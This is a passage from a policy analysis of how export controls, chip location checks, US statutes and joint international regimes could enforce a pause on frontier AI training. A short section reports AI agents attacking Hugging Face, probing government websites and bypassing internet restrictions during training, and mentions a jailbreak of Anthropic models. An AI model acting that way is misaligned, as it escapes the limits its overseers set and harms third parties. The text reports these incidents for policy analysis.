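The objection is much weaker against location checks. Having a chip sign a random number doesn't give anyone the power to stop the chip, and the owner can know exactly what the program does. Nvidia seems to accept the difference, since it now requires some customers to run such a program while telling the press "There is no kill switch". The quotation is from a CNBC report that Vietnam Star reprinted.

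China has raised the same fear as a buyer. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, after American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips. The regulator published no technical evidence, and China also had a commercial reason to raise doubts about an American product. Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location* notes that Nvidia denied the allegations. Still, a government that expects a rival to control its computers from abroad has good reason to worry, and it would worry permanently if a kill switch were proven.

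Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, take this problem seriously, pointing to long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards. They prefer an open design in which experts from every side can question each choice. If countries trusted each other too little for that, each side could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock unless the two processors agreed. They suggest this duplication might raise the added cost from perhaps 5 per cent to 10 per cent of the chip's price.

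Inspectors would also have to check that factories followed the design. Aarne and Petrie propose testing one finished device in a thousand in detail, which gives a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. But 80 H100-class chips can do enough computation in a year to reach the draft treaty's training ban, and the chance of catching one from a batch of 80 compromised chips is only about 8 per cent. Cameras in the factory and random distribution of chips to buyers would add some protection, though Aarne and Petrie give no figure for the measures combined.

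### Privacy, sales and the chips already in use

Scher and Thiergart note that a location check could be limited to showing the general area where a chip is, and inspectors would not have to enter the building. Nvidia's service collects much more, including how busy each chip is, and a competitor could use that to learn when a company starts a large training run. Guarantee processors could keep such information private, but Ansari sees an unavoidable trade-off between complete privacy and complete verification.

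Companies also fear losing customers. A foreign government might choose a slower Huawei chip if it thought Washington could switch off a faster American one. There is no good estimate of how many sales companies would lose. They would probably lose few over location checks while AI chips remain scarce, and more over a shutdown feature that only the United States controlled. If a treaty required the same feature in every country's chips, buyers would have no reason to switch suppliers, but China would have to put it in Huawei's chips too.

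None of this deals with the millions of chips already in use. Software can add location checks to some of them if their owners install it, but it can't add circuits. Owners of smuggled chips are the least likely to receive an update and have the most to lose from running it. Aarne and Petrie propose registering the older chips and managing them separately. A pause that began before the early 2030s would have to rely mainly on inspectors to supervise most of the chips it covered, perhaps helped by external limits on bandwidth.

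## Whether the controls can be applied inside the United States

Export law gives inspectors little authority to enter data centres inside the United States. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the legal basis for the chip rules, covers goods and technology that go abroad or to foreign people, so American companies can normally buy chips and train models on them at home without a licence.

### What the Export Control Reform Act covers

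The Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2018), directs the president to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An in-country transfer must take place "within the same foreign country", so BIS can apply that category to a new tenant in a Johor data centre, but not to one in Dallas.

Export controls cover some conduct inside the United States. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national is an export even if both people work in the same American office. If BIS put training methods on the control list, American developers would need licences before sharing them with many of their foreign researchers. That might slow a developer down, but its employees who are US citizens or permanent residents could continue the work.

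The president must also control what Americans do, wherever they are, that relates to nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons and a few similar things. Americans need a licence for activities that "may support" the design or production of such weapons. A government that believed a model could help people make biological weapons might argue that training the model is one of these activities. The argument looks weak, because the Act refers to "specific" weapons and a general-purpose model supports them only if somebody later uses it for that purpose.

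The Act is a better basis for a register of chips. It allows BIS to demand the information it needs to enforce the Act from Americans as well as foreigners. Several smuggling cases involved chips bought or stored in the United States, including some that Hsu bought from a supplier in North Carolina. BIS could reasonably argue that it must know who bought chips in the United States to trace those that were diverted, and could require sellers to report those sales. Sellers might object that Congress meant to allow specific enquiries rather than a permanent register. A rule on how American buyers use their chips would be much harder to justify, since it would not help BIS control exports.

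The Act also treats any company organised under US law as American, even if its parent is Chinese. According to Siasat's *US senators target China tech loopholes*, a bill called the ADVERSARIES Act would make BIS review whether US affiliates of listed companies can obtain products that their foreign parents cannot. The bill would not itself stop those affiliates from obtaining the products.

### The letter that took two models offline

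An export restriction can still disrupt AI inside the United States. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, the same kind of letter it had used to restrict the H20 chip. The letter required a licence for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the company's Mythos and Fable models, including to its own foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). By the end of June the department had authorised the models' release to specific trusted partners.

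The government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards that stop a model from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic considered the flaw minor. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the letter the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), such letters usually concern specific buyers who may be involved in weapons programmes, and no earlier letter was as broad as this one.

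The letter is a poor model for a pause. It restricted access to finished models, but Anthropic could still train new ones with its American staff. It affected American customers only because the company could not tell them apart from foreign ones, a problem that better identity checks would solve.

The letter's legal basis is also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a user's prompt does not "release" a model, because the user never sees its weights or source code. The government might reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities through distillation. But when someone gives a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program, BIS does not treat that as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein finds the government's position more plausible, at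 least for dangerous outputs such as instructions for a cyberattack, which might count as controlled technology. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the letter in court on 23 June.

### Whether BIS may regulate a service

Lawyers have raised a similar objection to the November rule on rented computing. WilmerHale argues that BIS appears to be expanding its authority under the Act, because the rule regulates both chip exports and a service that foreign data centres provide. BIS can answer that the licence requirement applies to the hardware, and that the Act's definition of a transfer includes a change of use abroad. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) takes a milder view, finding that the rule narrows BIS's old exemption for computing services but does not entirely overturn it.

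The Remote Access Security Act would settle the question by adding remote access to the activities that BIS may license. The House passed it by 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but the Senate has not. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills, wrote in *H.R. 2683, Remote Access Security Act* that BIS "is not authorized" to act when foreign entities use technology remotely. The preceding sentence refers to BIS's "current regulations", so CBO may have been describing those regulations rather than interpreting the statute.

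Congress sometimes passes a law to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has. But BIS's earlier statements could weaken its case in court. In 2000 the Supreme Court held that the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate tobacco, partly because the agency had spent decades denying that it had the authority. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most BIS decisions from the usual court review of agency action, so a data-centre operator that sued would have to argue that BIS had exceeded the Act or violated the Constitution.

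Even if the bill became law, it would cover only foreign users. BIS might then require a licence for a Chinese company to rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia, but an American company could use the same chips without one. The budget office expected BIS to need seven more employees to run the system, far fewer than it would need to supervise domestic training.

### The Defense Production Act

A president who wanted a pause without new legislation would probably look first to the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers' and lets the president allocate materials and facilities for national defence. In theory, the president could direct so many AI chips to military work that few were left for commercial training.

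The President could control how a material is distributed across the civilian market only if he found that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. The shortage of AI chips would support those findings. But Congress wrote the law to get things produced, and a developer could argue that stopping production is outside its purpose. The developer might also cite the "major questions" doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic importance. In 1952 the Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it.

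Recent threats to use the law have had the opposite purpose. In February 2026 the Pentagon warned that it might invoke the Act to use Anthropic's products more freely than the company allowed. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) cites Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University, as saying that the government had never used the Act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe, or to dictate a company's terms of service. According to the Russian news agency TASS, Trump said in June that he would consider using the Act on AI developers but was not sure he would have to.

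The Act has been more useful for collecting information. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used it to require developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of their safety tests. Owners of clusters above 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

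A future president could restore the reporting duty without Congress, and with a lower threshold. Companies could object that a power to survey the defence industry does not allow permanent supervision of commercial AI. Courts would probably accept a duty to report more readily than an order to stop development.

### Emergency powers and checks on cloud customers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most US sanctions, lets the president block transactions during a declared emergency. The threat must come largely from abroad, and the transaction must involve property in which a foreigner has an interest. The president might use it against a foreign investor in an American data centre, but would struggle to use it against an American company training on chips it already owns.

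The emergency law also protects "informational materials" such as books and films from most controls, and a developer could argue that a model or its output qualifies. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS's export rules lack this protection. But the Export Control Reform Act bars BIS from controlling most items that the emergency law protects, so the same argument might work against an export restriction.

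Import restrictions might do more, because TSMC makes most leading American-designed chips in Taiwan, and the trade law behind the January 2026 chip tariff lets the president limit imports that threaten national security. A quota could slow the growth of American computing capacity, but it would not affect chips already installed or those made in Arizona. Importers could argue that the danger comes from how Americans use the chips, not from importing them.

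In January 2024 BIS used the emergency law to propose identity checks for cloud companies. American providers would have had to verify their foreign customers and report when one trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the rule. Under the rule, the government would have learned of some training runs that foreign customers carried out in the United States, but extending the checks to American customers would need a different legal basis. Providers might also challenge demands for their records. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles law that let police see hotel guest registers without giving the hotel a chance to object before a neutral official.

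### States, building permits and electricity

States don't need a foreign connection to regulate a company. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A state could also ban training above some limit, but a developer could argue that the ban burdened interstate commerce, or it could move the training to another state. Congress could also override the ban. In March 2026 the White House urged Congress to override burdensome state AI laws, according to WSOC-TV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*.

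Limits on new buildings have a firmer legal footing, because states and local governments have long controlled land use. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that voters passed more than 40 measures to restrict data centres in November 2026. Texas matters particularly. Heffernan's *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to such limits, says SemiAnalysis expects the state to supply nearly 30 per cent of the American data-centre capacity due to open in 2028. Builders could sue if an authority ignored its own planning rules or cancelled permits they had already relied on.

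Regulators can also delay a grid connection or require large users to cut back in an emergency. Refusing power to a site because it trains AI models would be harder to defend, since utilities generally may not discriminate unfairly between customers. Several of the largest AI companies have promised the White House that they will build or buy new power supplies for their data centres. Control of the grid would give regulators less influence over data centres with power plants on site.

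None of these limits on construction or electricity would apply specifically to training. A company short of capacity could stop serving some customers and use the chips to train a new model.

### What a new law would need

Two bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Democrats in the House would restrict AI development directly. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act would stop the construction and expansion of large AI data centres, including those above 20 megawatts. Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) reports that the freeze would last until Congress passed laws on matters such as jobs, electricity prices and federal approval of AI products.

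Heffernan adds that the bill would ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. Export controls would help enforce a domestic freeze by making it harder for companies to build abroad instead. But companies could keep training models in existing American data centres. At about 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, even a 20-megawatt site could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in about two weeks.

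The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, is much closer to a pause. As Heffernan describes it, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an AI system that had used 10^25 operations or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. Superintelligence would be banned permanently. People who recklessly broke these rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. Tying the end of the pause to staffing is odd, because a president or the Senate could prolong it by leaving posts empty.

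Neither bill, on these accounts, includes the full set of powers that a government would need to enforce a training limit:

| Power | Closest existing law or bill | What a domestic pause would add |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | Monthly reports on some American-owned sites abroad | Serial numbers, owners and locations of chips inside the United States |
| Licence to train | Superintelligence bill's pause at 10^25 operations | A licence for large clusters, covering tenants as well as owners |
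| Inspection | Rules for chemical plants under a 1998 law | Access to data centres and their records of use |
| Shutdown order | June 2026 letter to Anthropic, for access to models | Power to stop training, with clear standards and a quick appeal |

The chemical rules are a useful precedent because BIS runs them. Under the 1998 law that Congress passed to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, American plants declare certain chemicals to BIS, which helps international inspectors check the plants. If a plant refuses entry, the government must get a warrant. A law on data centres could use the same procedure, which would avoid a dispute over whether AI is one of the few closely regulated industries that officials can inspect without a warrant.

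Companies could challenge a training ban under the First Amendment. In a 2000 case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech. A limit on computing power would be easier to defend than a ban on models that express particular ideas, because it applies regardless of a model's output. Companies might also demand compensation for idle data centres. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to payment. That ruling helps the case for a temporary pause but not for a permanent one.

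Political support is a more immediate problem. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat agreed, overriding a Trump veto would take at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Democrats do not all agree. Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania opposes a data-centre moratorium because he thinks it would hand China the lead. A law requiring developers to manage risks from their most advanced models has better prospects, as Crowell & Moring finds that the idea has support in both parties.

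### What companies have done voluntarily

OpenAI has paused some training without a legal order. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models. Associated Press linked that decision to agents that had probed US government websites, while Press Trust of India linked it to an agent that had bypassed internet restrictions during training.

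These pauses show that a leading developer can interrupt important work at short notice. But OpenAI decided what to stop and when it was safe to restart, and its competitors did not have to pause. A pause that lasts weeks is also much easier for a company to bear than one that lasts years.

The White House accord of 29 September commits companies to even less. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to press reports. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary framework for self-regulation. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president said the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. None of the reported terms requires anyone to stop training.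 Auditors could still be useful in a later pause if the companies gave them access to records of chip use.

A joint pause would carry an antitrust risk that OpenAI's own pauses did not. Competitors who agree to limit their output may violate antitrust law, and the Justice Department, state attorneys general or customers could sue them. The Defense Production Act might help, because it allows the president to approve voluntary agreements that serve national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this provision during the Covid-19 pandemic to let suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment. The provision might also cover the limits that Amodei wants companies to agree on, if the president found that rapid AI progress threatened national defence. Because such agreements are voluntary, a developer could refuse to sign.

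## Whether several states could run the controls together

An American limit on training would not bind a developer in Hangzhou or Riyadh, so a wider pause needs other governments to take part. The United States sets the chip thresholds, decides licence applications and applies both controls to foreign factories through the foreign direct product rule. Other governments mostly adjust to its decisions.

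In a shared regime, members would agree on one list of controlled chips and machines and apply one licence policy, so that a buyer refused by one member could not turn to another. The biggest change is that each member would let outsiders check the chips on its territory. If a Malaysian company and a Texan company each ordered 1,000 B200s, the same rule would apply to both orders, both sets of chips would go on a common register, and inspectors from other members could visit either site.

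From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan ran export controls together through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Any member could block another's sale of a listed item to the Soviet bloc or China. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, has 42 members and a common list, but each member decides its own licences. Its members include Russia, which can block changes to the list, but not China. Al Ramiah and colleagues name Wassenaar as a model for a pause, alongside the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Wassenaar is the weakest of these models because it has no inspectors and its members do not decide together who may buy.

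### What other governments control now

| Government | Its own measures | American influence |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Licences for ASML's more advanced machines since 2023, and for some measuring equipment since 2025 | Strong |
| Japan | Licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment since July 2023 | Strong |
| Taiwan | Permits for sales to Huawei and the foundry SMIC since June 2025 | Some, alongside Taiwan's own security concerns |
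| South Korea | Few measures aimed at AI chips or their memory | Its companies mostly follow American rules directly |
| Malaysia | Permits to export or tranship AI chips of US origin since July 2025 | Strong |
| Singapore | Enforces lists that many countries have agreed, and prosecutes fraud | Limited |

The Dutch and Japanese rules followed a January 2023 understanding with Washington that the three governments never published. Neither country's rules name China, and each government decides its own licences. When BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking machines in December 2024, it exempted equipment from both countries but not machines made in South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia or Singapore. A government can therefore keep the licensing decision by writing its own controls, since the United States may otherwise apply the American rule to its companies. The MATCH Act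 would increase this pressure on the Netherlands and Japan.

South Korea has less room to refuse joint controls than its place in the supply chain suggests. Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, but they need American permission to bring equipment into their large factories in China. BIS withdrew their standing permission at the end of 2025 and replaced it with one-year approvals.

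Singapore's government says it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral controls, although it does not want companies using Singapore to evade them. This helps explain why its prosecutors charged the defendants in the Nvidia server case with fraud.

China can also inflict economic harm on countries that cooperate. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, European car makers ran short of parts, and the Dutch government suspended its control order in November. The dispute did not concern AI chips, but other governments will have noticed how quickly the export block caused shortages.

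Most of these measures apply to goods leaving a country. Malaysia's permit requirement, for example, doesn't cover chips that stay in Johor and are used to train models. Its trade minister has promised to make data centres disclose their chip imports, which is closer to what a pause would require. None of the six governments is publicly known to have offered to let foreign inspectors count the AI chips in its data centres.

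### Keeping, counting and finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under control. They divide the work into three tasks:

1. **Preventing escape.** Chips in monitored sites must stay there and do only permitted work.
2. **Preventing uncontrolled acquisition.** Every new chip must go from the factory to a monitored site.
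3. **Detecting hidden capacity.** Inspectors must find the chips that owners did not declare when the agreement began.

They expect the first two tasks to remain possible even if the agreement covers very small groups of chips. If inspectors cannot tell what a monitored site is doing, they can cut its power. If they cannot track new chips, governments can stop production, because so few factories, packaging plants and memory makers exist. Lower thresholds would make both tasks more expensive and make chips stolen in transit more useful to a cheat. Eventually someone might build a small secret factory, but that factory would still be easier to find than a secret data centre large enough to matter by then.

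Finding hidden chips has no such fallback, because a building can't be switched off until someone knows about it. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore conclude that finding hidden chips will be the first task to fail as the threshold falls. Counting new chips successfully would make the search easier, because inspectors would then only have to look for chips that existed at the start, and those would gradually wear out.

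Existing plans cover the search for hidden sites less than any other task. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, those by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre include no method for it.

#### What Epoch AI's count covers

Epoch AI's count, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, gives an idea of the starting point. But Epoch has placed only 15 per cent of the total, about 3 million, in particular facilities. Epoch was looking for large, visible data centres, so a government with access to sales records and building permits could do much better. (Epoch often counts computing in H100-equivalents, and the 20.2 million may be in that unit rather than in physical chips.)

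The 4.5 million chips not traced to a company include 1.12 million that Epoch attributes to China. That figure for China looks low, since Zakaria's count for ChinaTalk in April 2026 found about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Differences in date and method may explain some of the gap, but the two sides would have to resolve it before they could agree on a register.

Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after a more thorough search, which puts a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A single site with that many chips would draw about a gigawatt, so anyone cheating would almost certainly have to spread them across many sites.

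### How small a site can hide

Satellite images show data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers are unusual on buildings that small. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3 per cent of smaller buildings.

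A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units. A classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample, but missed all four of the smaller ones.

The table compares these sizes with the thresholds in American rules and in three proposals for a pause.

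| Size in H100-equivalents | What applies at that size |
|---|---|
| 1 | A seller needs a US licence to ship to China |
| More than 16 | Scher and colleagues would require a declared, monitored site |
| About 100 | Miotti would require a licence |
| 758 | A seller needs a US licence if a foreign data centre rents this much to Chinese companies |
| About 1,000 | Aguirre would require a licence |
| About 10,000 | Satellites reliably detect the site, and Miotti would ban anything larger |
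| About 100,000 | Aguirre would ban anything larger |

Satellites can reliably find a site only if it is at least about 13 times the American rental limit and more than 600 times the draft treaty's limit. At 40 per cent of full speed, 9,000 hidden H100s could reach 10^24 operations in about three days and 10^25 in about a month, but would need almost nine years to reach 10^27. Satellite searches could therefore help a lot in enforcing the two proposals with a ceiling of 10^27 operations, but very little in enforcing the other two.

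All this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger ones would be hard to hide. A site with 100,000 could reach even 10^27 operations in less than ten months.

Electricity records are of limited help in finding data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, which inspectors could visit one by one. The same study puts the number above 0.1 megawatts, or about 100 H100s, at 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of ordinary American businesses use a similar amount of power. An owner could also generate power on site and leave no record with a utility.

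The search will get harder each year, because better training methods and faster chips both shrink the site needed to train an AI of a given ability. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, better methods alone would let a shipping container of chips do the work of today's 10,000 H100s in a little over four years.

People may be a better source than satellites. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff to work well, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that national intelligence agencies would pass what they find to an international body, as they do with nuclear programmes. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study, so intelligence agencies may also be able to find smaller sites than the public research suggests, though small sites have few employees who could talk.

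Koopmanschap and Barten do not consider how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, or what the other members of a shared regime would do after finding a violation. Such a regime would face both political problems immediately.

### Supercomputers in the 1980s and 1990s

The United States has used export controls before to limit what foreign owners could do with a computer. In the 1980s, American and Japanese companies made nearly all supercomputers. Weapons designers and codebreakers wanted the machines, as did weather forecasters, so the two governments coordinated their export controls from the mid-1980s. They let companies sell fairly freely to close allies, blocked sales of the most powerful machines to the Soviet bloc and China, and required safeguards from many other countries.

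A licence could require guards around the clock, restricted entry, limits on remote access, and a log of who used the machine and for what. The supplier or American officials could visit to check. In 1987 the United States agreed to sell India a Cray X-MP/14, a weaker model than India had requested, for weather forecasting in New Delhi. India accepted restrictions on access and use, but in 1988 it founded a state centre to build its own supercomputers. The centre had a working machine by 1991. Chinese accounts of the period describe an imported computer for oil exploration kept in a glass-walled room under foreign supervision.

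The thresholds rose repeatedly. The rules measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops), and in the early 1990s a machine counted as a supercomputer at 195. The Clinton administration raised that to 1,500 in 1994. From 1996, sellers to China, India or Russia needed a licence for computers above 2,000 Mtops if the buyer was military, and above 7,000 if the buyer was civilian. By 2002 the limit was 190,000, almost a thousand times the early-1990s threshold. Ordinary processors were improving quickly, manufacturers were lobbying for higher limits, and customers could join many small computers into a large one. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as powerful enough to fall under the export rules.

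Enforcement also suffered after the 1996 change. Machines from Silicon Graphics and IBM reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories without the necessary licences, and a Sun computer went to a Chinese military institute. Congress then required officials to visit every machine above 2,000 Mtops delivered to such countries. Ordinary business servers soon passed that level, so inspectors spent time on machines of little military interest. China did not accept visits until 1998, and then only if its trade ministry arranged them.

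The safeguards are the most encouraging precedent for a pause. Governments have accepted outside supervision of how a computer is used as a condition of getting it, and today's chip licences require much less. However, officials supervised a small number of machines that cost millions of dollars each, often with the supplier's engineers already in the building. A pause would have to cover millions of chips, including those of the countries that write the rules.

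The history of the thresholds is less encouraging, because they were meant to keep buyers some distance behind the United States and so could rise as American computers improved. A pause needs a limit that stays fixed or falls, but faster hardware, sales pressure and the linking of small machines all push it up. Limits on AI chips have begun to loosen too. In 2022 the TPP threshold for a chip was 4,800, and since January 2026 BIS has reviewed sales to China case by case for chips up to 21,000.

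Nuclear safeguards are a better model for inspections, but a pause could not copy their exemption for the nuclear powers. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency account for their nuclear material, and in return they get access to civilian technology. The five recognised nuclear powers do not have to do this, although they have voluntarily opened some civilian sites to the agency. If an AI agreement exempted the countries with the most chips, it would not cover most of the training it was meant to limit.

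### What Beijing objects to, and what the talks produced

China's objections to American controls are largely about who makes the rules. After BIS issued the November rule on rented computing, China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of having "abused export controls" and of interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*). "Long-arm jurisdiction" is its usual term for applying American law abroad.

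These complaints would be weaker against a rule that China had helped to write and that also bound American companies. In October Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, called for China and the United States to "jointly discuss globally-applicable rules and standards" for AI, according to Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Those rules could include a shared regime, but he did not propose limits on training or offer inspections.

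So far, the United States and China have talked about warning each other of accidents. At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

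Even the incident channel lacks a reliable supply of information. In the Chinese-language opinion piece *美中AI安全沟通渠道须具备什么要素*, 李 and 赫德林 point out that no US federal law expressly requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Some states do require reports, but the White House accord of September sets no deadline for notifying regulators. If a company does not report an accident, its government may be unable to warn other governments about it.

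The November rule took effect on 19 November, the day the two presidents met again in Shenzhen. In its account of the meeting, China called for more coordination on AI safety and for keeping the technology under human control, but did not mention chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. On the public record, neither summit produced a commitment to count chips, inspect data centres or change export licences.

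### Do the controls keep China out or bring it to the table?

Critics of the controls argue that they make China unlikely to join any agreement. If the United States has spent four years trying to keep China behind in AI, Chinese leaders have good reason to see an American proposal for a halt as a way to make the US lead permanent. The controls also encourage China to make its own chips, much as restrictions on the Cray supercomputer encouraged India to build its own. As China makes more chips, the United States has less to offer in return for cooperation. Bessent described a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

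Supporters of the controls can reply, with some evidence, that a country bargains hardest to remove restrictions that hurt it. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said after the Shenzhen summit that "China needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Five days after the November rule took effect, China extended its suspension of curbs on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, though it could have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* quotes a Commerce Ministry researcher, Zhou Mi, who said China was being patient but had "many options".

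That shows China is willing to bargain over trade. It is little evidence either way about training limits, which neither side has proposed. China may also be stalling, which makes sense for a government that expects its own chips to improve. In *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), the Taiwanese scholar Kuo Yu-jen says Xi's aim at the summits was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking".

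An older case supports both sides. In 1991 the United States restricted sales of satellites and high-speed computers to China because of Chinese missile exports. China promised to follow an international agreement on missile technology, and the United States lifted the restrictions in 1992. In 1993 the United States concluded that China had sent missile parts to Pakistan, and it imposed new sanctions. The restrictions led China to make a promise, but with no inspections the two governments were soon arguing about whether China had kept it. China has since joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate export controls on nuclear goods, so it does not reject shared controls on principle.

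The reply holds only if the United States is willing to give up the controls. Most people who support denying chips to China don't want to trade the controls for anything. The AI Overwatch Act would make a trade harder, because a president could not promise licences that a statute required BIS to refuse. VOA reports that Trump has also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which would seem to rule out foreign inspectors in Texas. The offer also loses value as Chinese factories produce more chips.

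The critics are probably right about the controls as the United States now uses them, since Washington is asking China to accept a disadvantage and offering nothing in return. An offer to relax the controls in exchange for limits on both countries would be different, particularly because a limit on American developers may be worth more to Beijing than any number of H200s. Nobody has made that offer, so there is no direct evidence of how China would respond. An inexpensive first step would be for each government to declare how many chips it has at a few large sites that satellites can already see, and let the other's inspectors check the count.
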